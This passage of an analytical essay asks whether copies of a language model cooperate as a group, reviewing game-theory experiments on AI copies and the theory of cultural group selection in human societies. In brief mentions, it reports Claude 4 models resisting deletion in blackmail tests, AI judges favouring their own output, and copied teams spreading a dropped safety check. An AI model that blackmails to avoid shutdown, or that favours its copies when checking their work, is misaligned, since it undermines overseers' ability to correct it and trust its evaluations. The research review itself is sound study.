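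These clans are still not superorganisms. Most emulations identify more with their own job and team than with their clan. Trust within clans also leads to nepotism, which is a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, so this society needs strong rules against it.

### Which premises hold for language models?

Developers already restart language models constantly, as Carlini did in the compiler project. Resetting restores the trained norms exactly, as Shulman's argument requires. But Hanson's objection also applies, because a fresh instance lacks what the last one learned. Developers compensate with memory files, which reintroduce the variation and drift that resetting was supposed to prevent.

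A language model should accept deletion more easily than an emulation, because it has no evolved self-concern to overcome, whereas an emulation would inherit humans' evolved fear of death. A language model can still act as if it had such a concern, as Claude 4 models did in the blackmail tests, but better training reduced that behaviour.

This weakens the premise about competition. Superorganisms win in Shulman's market because rival emulations refuse to be deleted. If every company can freely delete and restart its models, doing so gives none of them an advantage.

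Goals make the biggest difference. An emulation's copies all start with one person's attachments and ambitions. A language model gets many of its goals from whoever is using it, so one instance may be bargaining for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. If both serve their users faithfully, they are opponents even though their weights are identical. A shared norm such as honesty could limit what either would do to win, but it would not give them a common aim.

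### Favouring one's own output

Researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own text, let alone a copy's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one group that found some ability, which fine-tuning greatly improved. It also describes work by Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent ability. When they asked models to find their own answer, the models just chose the one that seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) also found no stable self-recognition, but says developers may have trained commercial models to suppress it.

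Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other output of the same quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own output. On a coding test, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own. It was still 1.48 among the texts most predictable to the judge, so familiarity alone did not explain the bias.

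Some apparent self-preference has other causes. Whatever makes a model write in a certain style might also make it rate that style highly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges first seemed to favour their own selections, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labels that marked a selection as the judge's own or another model's did bias the judges.

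Whether copies favour each other may depend more on the names they are given than on their shared weights. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments, including word-association tasks where models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own name, company and chief executive. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences followed that identity. Two copies with different names might therefore not favour each other, and a copy might favour a rival model that shares its name.

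This bias isn't cooperation, because a judge that overrates its own model's work gives up nothing, and the instance that produced the work gains nothing unless the score affects what happens to it. The bias matters in practice mainly when one copy checks another's work, which is a version of Hanson's nepotism problem.

### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested cooperation directly by having pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies, the claim that they were playing themselves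 was false.

When both players were instructed to be selfish, telling them they were playing themselves raised GPT-4o's average contribution by 3.0 points per round and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.3. When both were instructed to put the collective first, telling them this lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.4. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. The increases in the selfish games shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, so the original effect depended heavily on the set-up.

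A third study used four real copies in each game. When told that the others were copies, Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less. The effect was therefore not consistent, and only seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

### Reasoning about a twin

Copies can have a reason to cooperate that does not depend on kinship or affection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects an exact copy to reason as it does can expect the copy to make the same choice. The only outcomes left to compare are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both players. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

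Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turned the argument into a formula. Let k be the probability that, if one player switches strategy, the other switches in the same way. Their game has the same payoffs as the example with helping prompts, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player. A player who thinks about switching to defection expects

k × 1 + (1 − k) × 3 = 3 − 2k

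This is less than 2 if k is greater than 1/2. The condition for cooperating is therefore kb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity (k) in place of relatedness (r). If operators assign prompts at random, r is zero, but k is still 1 for exact copies. Similarity can therefore give copies a reason to cooperate without making cooperative prompts more likely to spread.

The researchers told nine models that another agent's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to theirs, and sampled each model's choice ten times at each level of similarity. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, although it cooperated more consistently when the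 prompt also named a test as the source of the similarity score.

The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players, so their cooperation looks like calculation rather than altruism. The calculation was sometimes poor, since Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from dice or coin tosses. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is a serious limitation for large teams.

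If this explanation is right, a partner need not be a copy for a model to cooperate with it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that larger models always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with copies and with one another, but defected when paired with a smaller model that usually defected.

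That result also shows why comparing a model's behaviour towards copies with its behaviour towards other models can be misleading. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of 16 models cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less. A cooperative model will meet less cooperative partners among other models than among its copies, so a drop in its cooperation does not prove that it prefers copies.

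Similarity may help simply because similar models understand each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself. They measured how similarly the two models in each pair represented the same texts internally. In a game where one player guessed the other's secret word from a hint, the most similar pairs were predicted to guess correctly about 66% more often than the least similar. More similar pairs also earned more in a public goods game and when dividing a dollar. The link between similarity and performance remained after the researchers accounted for whether the two models were identical. It was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers, which suggests that understanding words in similar ways matters more than being the same model.

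### When copies need to do different things

Copies can share a goal and still fail to achieve it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models for simple answers, such as a letter or a city. Some participants earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, others for giving a different one. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

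The copies did slightly worse than two players picking at random from just four equally likely answers, who would agree 25% of the time. They had other answers available, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure one, but copies that reason alike tend to think of the same obscure answer. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy changed their reasoning but had little effect on the results. They did better when the researchers told them to list many answers and pick one at random.

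In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 13 models playing with copies of themselves. They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 meant equilibrium, 1 the best joint result and −1 the worst. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models did well when players were rewarded for choosing the same action but scored below −0.5 when players had to choose different ones. Only the 11 smaller models were tested in teams, and most of them scored below equilibrium in nearly every type of team game with three possible actions. Every model knew that it was playing with copies, so the experiment cannot show whether that knowledge helped.

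Teams can avoid this problem by giving copies different inputs, as the Fermat team did with its lead agent and its shared record of claimed tasks.

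## What is cultural group selection, and how well does it explain human cooperation?

Kinship can explain why the cells of a body cooperate, but not why people risk their lives alongside strangers. The Turkana, a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya, raid their neighbours for cattle. An average raiding party has 315 men, and some have a thousand. Most of the men are not close relatives, and they come from so many places that concern for their reputations can't be the only thing holding a party together. People who avoid the fighting also share the benefits of victory, so each man would seem to do best by staying at home. Formal models suggest that group selection on genes could support warfare only in groups of up to a few dozen people.

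Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explain such cooperation with cultural group selection. Neighbouring groups have different norms, and the differences last because people learn their norms from those around them. Groups whose norms help them cooperate do better than others, and those norms spread. Darwin made a similar argument about tribes in the 1870s. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) sets out the modern case, which other researchers have disputed.

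One of their examples comes from a Tanzanian village where two ethnic groups live side by side. Members of both played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers ever measured, and the Pimbwe made quite low ones. The Sukuma have an elaborate system of village government, provide public goods much more effectively, and are expanding. One village can't show that the Sukuma's norms caused their success, but cultural group selection depends on differences like these between groups.

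### Conquest, imitation and migration

A norm can spread because groups that have it grow faster or win wars, and so replace groups that don't. The losers need not die, because the winners can absorb them. People captured by the Comanche, for example, became Comanche within a generation or two, along with their children. MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009) quotes an argument that selection on culture can be "powerful precisely when genetic selection at the group level ...", because absorbing defeated groups mixes the genes of neighbouring peoples, but the newcomers learn the winners' norms.

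This route is slow. In 1995 Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how often groups in Papua New Guinea had died out or been absorbed by others. At those rates, a norm that benefited its group would take 500 to 1,000 years, or about 20 to 40 generations, to spread to most groups. Richerson and colleagues consider this consistent with the gradual growth of human societies over the past 10,000 years, but it is much too slow to explain changes within a lifetime.

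Cultural group selection can work faster when groups imitate successful neighbours. British manufacturers were the first to make synthetic dyes, but German firms persuaded provincial governments to pay for university chemists, whose students staffed the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market, and British and American institutions later copied the German system on a large scale. Institutions can be hard to copy, though, because outsiders seldom see all the rules working together, and the rules may have no effect until many people follow them.

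People can also move to a more successful group and adopt its norms. The group they leave gets smaller and weaker, which may push its leaders to borrow foreign norms. Expanding empires often combined all these processes, conquering some peoples, assimilating others and attracting migrants with their prosperity.

### How groups stay different

Migration can also destroy the differences between groups that the theory depends on. Suppose 90% of the people in one village share their wells with strangers, but only 10% do in the next village. Each generation, the villages exchange a tenth of their people. If each child copies one adult at random, the gap between the villages shrinks by a fifth per generation. After ten generations, it has fallen from 80 percentage points to about nine.

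Conformist transmission, which means copying the majority more often than its share of the population alone would predict, can preserve the gap. The first exchange of people lowers the share in the first village from 90% to 82%. Suppose each child now looks at three randomly chosen adults and does what most of them do. The share among the children is then

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91

The villages eventually settle at about 94% and 6%, and the difference lasts even though a tenth of the people move each generation. But conformity preserves bad norms as well as good ones, and makes it hard for a better norm to get started. If 10% of the adults followed a new norm, fewer than 3% of the children would.

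It is unclear how much people conform when cooperation is at stake. In experiments by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, people tended to copy whoever earned the most. This often reduced cooperation, because the highest earners in a group were the most selfish. Richerson and colleagues cite evidence that people conform mainly when they can't tell which behaviour pays best. Such uncertainty is probably common outside the laboratory, where the effects of a norm may take years to appear.

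Punishment can keep groups different without conformity. When a Turkana warrior shows cowardice on a raid, men of his own age group beat and fine him. If the penalty is worse than the danger, even selfish men will fight, including newcomers. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any norm, useful or harmful, if it does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the person punished. In an experiment in 16 societies, players could pay to punish others in their group. Cooperation was high where they punished people who contributed little, but in some societies they also punished people who contributed a lot, and cooperation there was low.

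Punishment benefits everyone in the group, including people who don't punish, so why does anyone do it? One answer is that people punish those who fail to punish. Another is that punishers gain something directly, as in many fishing and irrigation communities where they keep the fines. Krasnow and colleagues tested these ideas against each other in an experiment and found that people punished selectively, in ways that would get them more cooperation later. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that competition between groups made people more willing to punish defectors but not cooperators, as the theory predicts. The increase came from punishment becoming more conditional, though, not from a general readiness to punish.

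Accents, dress and other markers also help keep groups culturally distinct. Preschool children prefer to learn from people who share their accent, so they are less likely to copy a migrant.

### Selection within and between groups

Within a group, people who ignore a costly norm do better than those who follow it. But groups with many followers do better than groups with few. The Price equation can weigh these two effects against each other. The covariance between following a norm and succeeding has one part that lies between groups and another that lies within them, and each part is a slope multiplied by a variance:

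w̄ Δp = β_b V_b + β_w V_w

Here p is the share of all people who follow the norm. A person's w is the number of learners who take their norms from that person, and w̄ is the average. V_b is the variance between groups in the share of followers, and V_w is the average variance within groups. β_b is how much a group's average w rises if the group goes from no followers to all followers. β_w is a follower's w minus that of a non-follower in the same group. If following the norm lowers a person's w, β_w is negative and can be written as −c, where c is the size of the reduction. The equation has no term for transmission bias because it assumes that learners copy accurately.

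F_ST is the share of all the variation that lies between groups, V_b / (V_b + V_w). *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* compares it to R², the statistic for how much of the variation in something a model explains. The norm spreads if β_b V_b is greater than c V_w, which is the same as

β_b / c > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

Suppose the two villages start with equal numbers of people, and this time nobody moves. Each person has one learner, plus an extra amount equal to the share of the village that follows the norm, minus half a learner if the person follows it. (The fractions are averages.)

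| | First village | Second village | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of followers at the start | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Learners per follower | 1.4 | 0.6 | |
| Learners per non-follower | 1.9 | 1.1 | |
| Learners per person | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Share of followers among the learners | 87% | 6% | 53% |

The share of followers falls in both villages but rises overall, because the village with more followers grows faster. The benefit β_b and the cost c are both 0.5, so their ratio is 1. F_ST is 0.64, so the ratio needs to exceed only 0.56 for the overall share to rise. If the villages had started at 60% and 40%, F_ST would have been only 0.04 and the ratio would have needed to exceed 24. With the same benefit and cost, the overall share would have fallen from 50% to 41%.

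### Culture compared with genes

In 2009 Bell, Richerson and McElreath used this condition to compare culture with genes. They measured cultural differences between neighbouring countries using answers about attitudes and beliefs from the World Values Survey. The average F_ST was about 0.080 for culture and 0.005 for genes. A norm that disadvantages the individual could therefore spread if the benefit to the group was more than 11.5 times the individual's loss, but for a gene the ratio would have to exceed 199. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the thresholds based on medians, 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes.

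The comparison shows that group selection works far more easily on culture than on genes, but the required ratio of 11.5 is still high. This is why punishment is so important to the theory. If penalties make breaking a norm as bad for the individual as following it, c falls to zero and any benefit to the group is enough for group selection to favor the norm.

The averages also cover a wide range of values. Richerson and colleagues calculated F_ST for attitudes in many kinds of groups, including nations, religions and political parties. All the values were above 0.01, which corresponds to a threshold of 99, and some were above 0.6, which corresponds to a threshold of less than 1.

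Modern countries may be a poor guide to the small groups in which people lived for most of their history. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that drift could have made genetic differences between such groups larger. The economist Samuel Bowles used a genetic F_ST of 0.076 for ancestral groups, which would lower the threshold for genes to about 12, close to the one for culture. But Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, note that other researchers consider this estimate inflated. They cite a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

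### A test among Kenyan herders

Handley and Mathew also tested a prediction of the theory. If competition between cultural groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from groups culturally similar to their own. They interviewed 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture, water and livestock.

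Each person agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about norms, and the researchers calculated F_ST from the answers. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group.

| Groups compared | Cultural F_ST | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed |
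|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections of one ethnic group | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Different ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

By this measure, group selection has much more scope between ethnic groups than between clans. As predicted, approval of cooperation fell as F_ST rose, and an increase from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the estimated probability that a person would approve. Geographical distance had no significant effect. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits the idea that warfare has driven much of the selection.

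The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. When the story was about an unspecified "other ethnic group", the researchers used the same F_ST for everyone, the average over all six pairs of ethnic groups. The result therefore rests largely on people feeling more obliged to help their own ethnic group than outsiders, which many theories of cooperation would predict. The study asked about one specific pair of ethnic groups, and the answers went against the prediction. The Rendille approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on the Samburu's friendship.

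Distance and cultural difference were also hard to separate because they were strongly correlated (0.93). Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms, the best predictor of cooperation, were less correlated with distance (0.63). But the study measured what people approved of, which may differ from what they do. For example, Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

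Cultural differences do not always make groups hostile. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* mentions neighbouring groups of bonobos that tolerate one another despite having different traditions about which animals to hunt.

### Is it group selection at all?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2012 that cultural change is not natural selection in any strict sense. Genes copy themselves and mutate at random, whereas people invent customs deliberately, and successful empires grow rather than reproduce. The point about randomness is not a serious problem, since Godfrey-Smith's account allows for directed variation. Richerson and colleagues also cite evidence that culture is inherited with gradual changes, such as a study of Austronesian societies in which the best-fitting model had political complexity rising and falling in small steps.

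Pinker's point about offspring is stronger. Groups do have descendants when a norm spreads by conquest and the winners found new settlements, but when a norm spreads by imitation, it gains followers without any group reproducing. In that case it seems more accurate to say that the norm is evolving and that groups affect how well it spreads.

The evolutionary biologist Stuart West and colleagues have a different objection, which is that group selection and kin selection are two ways of doing the same calculation. In the simplest case, this is easy to show. Let B be the total benefit to the group when one person follows the norm, including that person's own share. The net benefit β_b is then B − c, and the condition for the norm to spread becomes

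F_ST × B > c

This is Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of relatedness, so group selection is a legitimate concept but not a rival to kin selection in the way people often assume. Researchers disagree about whether the two approaches remain equivalent when the benefit of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. Cultural group selection also explains how large groups of people who are not genetic relatives can have similar norms.

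West and colleagues also think culture helps explain how people come to behave as they do, but not why such behaviour evolved. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. When a firm goes bankrupt, its employees find other jobs and probably have as many children as they would have otherwise. The firm's practices may disappear, but nobody's genes have been selected against. Biologists who study reproduction therefore don't count this as selection, while those who study the spread of practices do.

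Researchers also disagree about whether the theory is meant to explain altruism. In some early versions, conformity leads people to follow norms that are against their own interests. In many later versions, punishment makes it in people's own interest to follow the norm, and groups that enforce different norms compete with each other. Evidence that people cooperate out of self-interest counts against those early versions but not the later ones.

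Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) say in *Cultural evolution* that vague terms cause similar trouble elsewhere in the field, for example in research on religion. Richerson and colleagues point to the early Christians, who helped one another more than their neighbours did, survived hardship better and won converts. Other researchers have proposed more generally that belief in "high gods" makes groups cooperative. But some of them define high gods as gods who care about cooperation, so it is not surprising to find this belief and cooperation together. Several experiments in which religious reminders made people more generous have also failed to replicate.

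### Who makes the norms?

Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in 2017 that people shape rules to suit themselves. A rule can then benefit a whole group without any competition between groups, either because the members see that they would all gain from it or because it suits whoever has the most influence.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described an example. In the 1970s, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey was overfishing its waters. After about ten years of trial and error, it settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. It arrived at this system without being conquered or copying a more successful neighbour.

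Handley and Mathew argue that self-interest cannot explain why cooperation stops at the boundary of the ethnic group. In one part of Turkana territory, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know how much harm it does them, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. But Turkana norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while discouraging raids on nearly a million other Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that if people designed norms for their own benefit, they would have discouraged raids on neighbouring ethnic groups too.

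This argument is not decisive, because self-interested people could want peace with another ethnic group and still be unable to get it. Turkana can punish other Turkana who steal cattle, but a peace with another group lasts only if both sides keep it. It is harder to see, though, how negotiation could have produced a norm shared by a million people, most of whom never meet. Cultural group selection can readily explain this, because norms can spread along with the groups that hold them.

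A survey of 60 societies by Oliver Curry and colleagues found broad agreement that it is good to help one's family and group, return favours and be brave. Yet if punishment can stabilize almost any norm, moral rules should vary widely between societies. Perhaps people everywhere prefer rules that serve them. But societies with very different rules may also have existed and lost out to others, so the survey fits both this explanation and cultural group selection.

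Handley and Mathew think the most direct evidence for cultural group selection comes from a study of businesses, in which more competition between firms led to more cooperation within them. But employees might cooperate more when their jobs are at risk, even if no firm replaces or imitates another. To show selection, researchers would have to follow many groups over time, record their norms, and see whether the more cooperative groups grew, attracted migrants or were imitated because of those norms.

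Richerson and colleagues themselves say they cannot precisely quantify how much cultural group selection has contributed compared with other processes. It seems better at explaining how a norm came to prevail over a large area than how the norm originated. For example, in Ostrom's study of groundwater in California, water users negotiated rules to stop themselves from draining a shared basin, without pressure from a rival group. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted the rules.

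## Does cultural group selection apply to groups of copies?

Neighbouring groups of people have different norms because people learn norms from those around them. Copies of one model get many of their norms from their weights, which are the same in every group. Whether cultural group selection applies to copies therefore depends on which norms can differ between groups, whether those differences last, and how a successful group could pass its norms on.

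### How much can groups of copies differ?

Suppose a company runs many teams on the same model, and training has made that model inclined to report failed tests. Every member of every team has this norm. The variance between and within teams is zero, so F_ST is undefined (zero divided by zero), and competition between the teams can neither spread the norm nor remove it. Competition can act only on things that differ between teams, such as prompts, memory files and local conventions.

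Now suppose the norm comes from a line in the prompts of half of all members, telling them to check a teammate's work before starting their own. This helps the team but takes time from the member's own tasks. The table shows how much the outcome depends on how these members are distributed among teams.

| How the norm is distributed | Variance between teams | Variance within teams | F_ST | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed |
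|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal teams with shares of 1, 1, 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four equal teams with shares of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 24 |
| Many teams of 4, filled at random | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Many teams of 64, filled at random | 0.004 | 0.246 | 0.016 | 63 |

An operator who writes one handbook for each team unintentionally creates the case in the first row. In randomly filled teams of n members, F_ST averages 1/n, so the required ratio is n − 1, and group selection quickly gets harder as teams grow.

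These ratios matter only if selection also acts within teams. The cost in the formula is the number of copies of its own prompt that a member loses by following the norm. If the operator copies whole teams and never picks out individual prompts, this cost is zero, and any benefit to the team is enough to favour the norm, even with an F_ST of 0.04. Saving the prompts of the best individual performers would bring back selection within teams. Human groups can't eliminate it, because somebody can nearly always copy a selfish neighbour.

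Norms in the weights can vary between firms that run different models. If one of two equal firms runs only a model with a certain norm and the other runs only a model without it, F_ST is 1. If each firm instead ran 80% its own model and 20% the other's, F_ST would fall to 0.36 and the ratio needed would be about 1.8. But only a few companies train leading models, so chance would strongly affect which norms survived.

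### Can a team have offspring?

Human organisations are bad at reproducing. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that companies compete, die and occasionally spin off others, but that a spin-off has little of its parent's character, much of which comes from a few people who can't be in two places. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations. For example, if each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations.

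The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the same argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies differ greatly in efficiency, and the differences last. If good companies could copy themselves, the descendants of one superb firm would have taken over industry after industry, which hasn't happened. Branwen extends the doubt to human cultures. Large cultures rarely die out, their survival has little to do with most of their thousands of practices, and those practices change quickly. Selection among cultures may only weed out some of the new mistakes. This also counts against cultural group selection among people, at least as an explanation of fine details.

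Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that companies staffed entirely by AI would escape this limit. The owner of a successful team could copy the whole team, including its members' skills, knowledge of the business and ways of working together, and put the copies to work on a thousand other projects. Companies could then pass on their culture almost perfectly, and competition would improve them much faster than it improves human firms.

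Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work, and parts of it conflict. It also predicts that a central AI would constantly absorb what all the copies had learned and send out new copies with the combined knowledge. That would make the firm more capable, but it would erase the differences between teams that selection depends on. If one firm absorbed the whole economy, the differences between firms would disappear too. Patel doesn't think this is inevitable, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless they are continually tested by profits and losses. Outside shareholders would also understand far less about the firm than its AI managers did, so they might reward whatever looked good in the accounts.

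As with weight files, accurate copying doesn't produce new variants, so copied teams would differ only through what happened to them afterwards. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that even one step of selection can matter, as when a self-copying machine loses its off switch. Teams of copies seem much more likely to change in this way than to slowly evolve anything complex. If the fastest team's notes happen to leave out a safety check, copying that team once can spread the omission to every project.

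A copied team can inherit behaviour from its saved history that its persona prompts don't contain. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world of 50 agents that researchers saved and restarted. In two of the restarts, one agent kept its persona prompt but received another agent's memories and conversation history. It then behaved like the agent whose memories it had. On a measure of shared vocabulary that goes up to 1, the similarity between its narration and that agent's rose from 0.01 before the swap to 0.47 in one case and 0.22 in the other. Some of this is probably continuation, because a model given pages of text in one voice tends to carry on in that voice. But the reason hardly matters for heredity, because the behaviour is passed on either way.

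Summaries pass on much less. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested six models in artificial worlds where the researchers knew what an agent ought to tell its successor. All six lost knowledge when a short summary replaced the full experience, and a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. So a team duplicated with all its files should closely resemble its parent, while a team that starts from a two-page handbook may be more like Yudkowsky's spin-offs.

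Engineers already breed teams in a limited way. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a program that treats a whole team's configuration as one candidate. To mutate it, the program changes one kind of component, such as the prompts, the tools or who talks to whom. It can also cross two configurations, giving the new team one parent's communication structure and prompts, models and tools from both.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) also calls the group its unit of evolution, but its program scores agents one at a time. The program picks the two agents with the best combination of performance and novelty and gives each the logs of both. Each agent then rewrites its own code. The method solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard test of software repair, compared with 56.7% for a similar method without sharing. But the "group" is a pair that lasts for one step and has no offspring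 as a group. In biological terms, the experiment shows the value of horizontal transmission between selected individuals.

### What happens when users copy whoever does best?

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied imitation on a larger scale. Their motivating example is an online service that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can help its own user by sending more requests, but if they all do, the service slows for everyone.

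The researchers simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also chose one of two attitudes, "Collective" or "Selfish". The model received the rules of a game and an attitude, wrote a strategy in plain language, and then turned it into a short computer program that played the game. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

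Each of the three games lasted 20 rounds. In the Public Goods Game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group shares double the total contributed. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone gets two units if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute gain one unit whatever happens. In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and if they all harvest intensively in the first round, nothing is left.

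In each generation, every user played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared results with another user picked at random, and adopted that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(π_other − π_own)))

where π is the total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who met someone 0.2 ahead switched 55% of the time. Small random changes kept every combination of model and attitude in play. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best.

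| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Imitation drove the large groups to selfish strategies and poor results in all three games. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to group selection. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of Collective users, and the high earnings of such groups can make up for what Collective users lose in other groups. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of Collective users.

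That explanation fits the direction of the results, but the Collective attitude did less well than it implies. The random changes turned Selfish users Collective as often as the reverse, so without selection the Collective share would have averaged 50%. In groups of four, the average share ended above 50% only in the Common Pool Resource game, and only slightly. In the other two games, selection worked against the Collective attitude even in small groups, though less strongly than in larger ones.

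In the Public Goods Game, each member earns two units a round if everyone in the group contributes and one unit if nobody does, and a contributor always earns one unit less than a non-contributor in the same group. The benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore 1. Under the threshold formula, randomly filled groups need a ratio of 3 if they have four members and 63 if they have 64, so unconditional contributors should lose in both. Collective users probably survived in the smaller groups because many of their strategies were conditional. A typical Claude or GPT strategy in this game kept contributing as long as at least one of the three others had done so in the last round. One player's choice can therefore keep a group of four contributing, but it makes almost no difference in a group of 64.

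Results from two-player games fit this account. With only one partner, a player can respond directly to every defection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among strategies written by newer models for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Selection also acted on the models, so the evolving population was not made up of copies of one model. Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 80% of the population in the Collective Risk Dilemma with groups of 64, while Gemini users of both attitudes made up 84% in the Common Pool Resource game with groups of four. In separate tests with one model at a time, results also got worse as the share of Selfish strategies grew, though how soon varied by model. In the Public Goods Game, welfare with Claude and GPT dropped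 sharply once the Collective share fell to about 40%, whereas welfare with Gemini stayed fairly high even when every strategy was Selfish.

Each group in the experiment broke up after one game, so no group could keep a norm of its own, do well because of it and pass it on. The results show that imitating successful individuals works out badly for large groups when nothing keeps groups separate.

### Does rivalry make teams of copies cooperate?

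Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, used teams that stayed together. They tested the idea that people cooperate more when repeated contact is combined with competition between groups than under either condition alone. In each run, six copies of a small open model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one version, everyone played everyone, without teams. In another, the copies formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. The combined version kept the two teams, but members also played their own teammates. The researchers ran each version five times per model.

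| Model | Cooperation without teams | Against the other team only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
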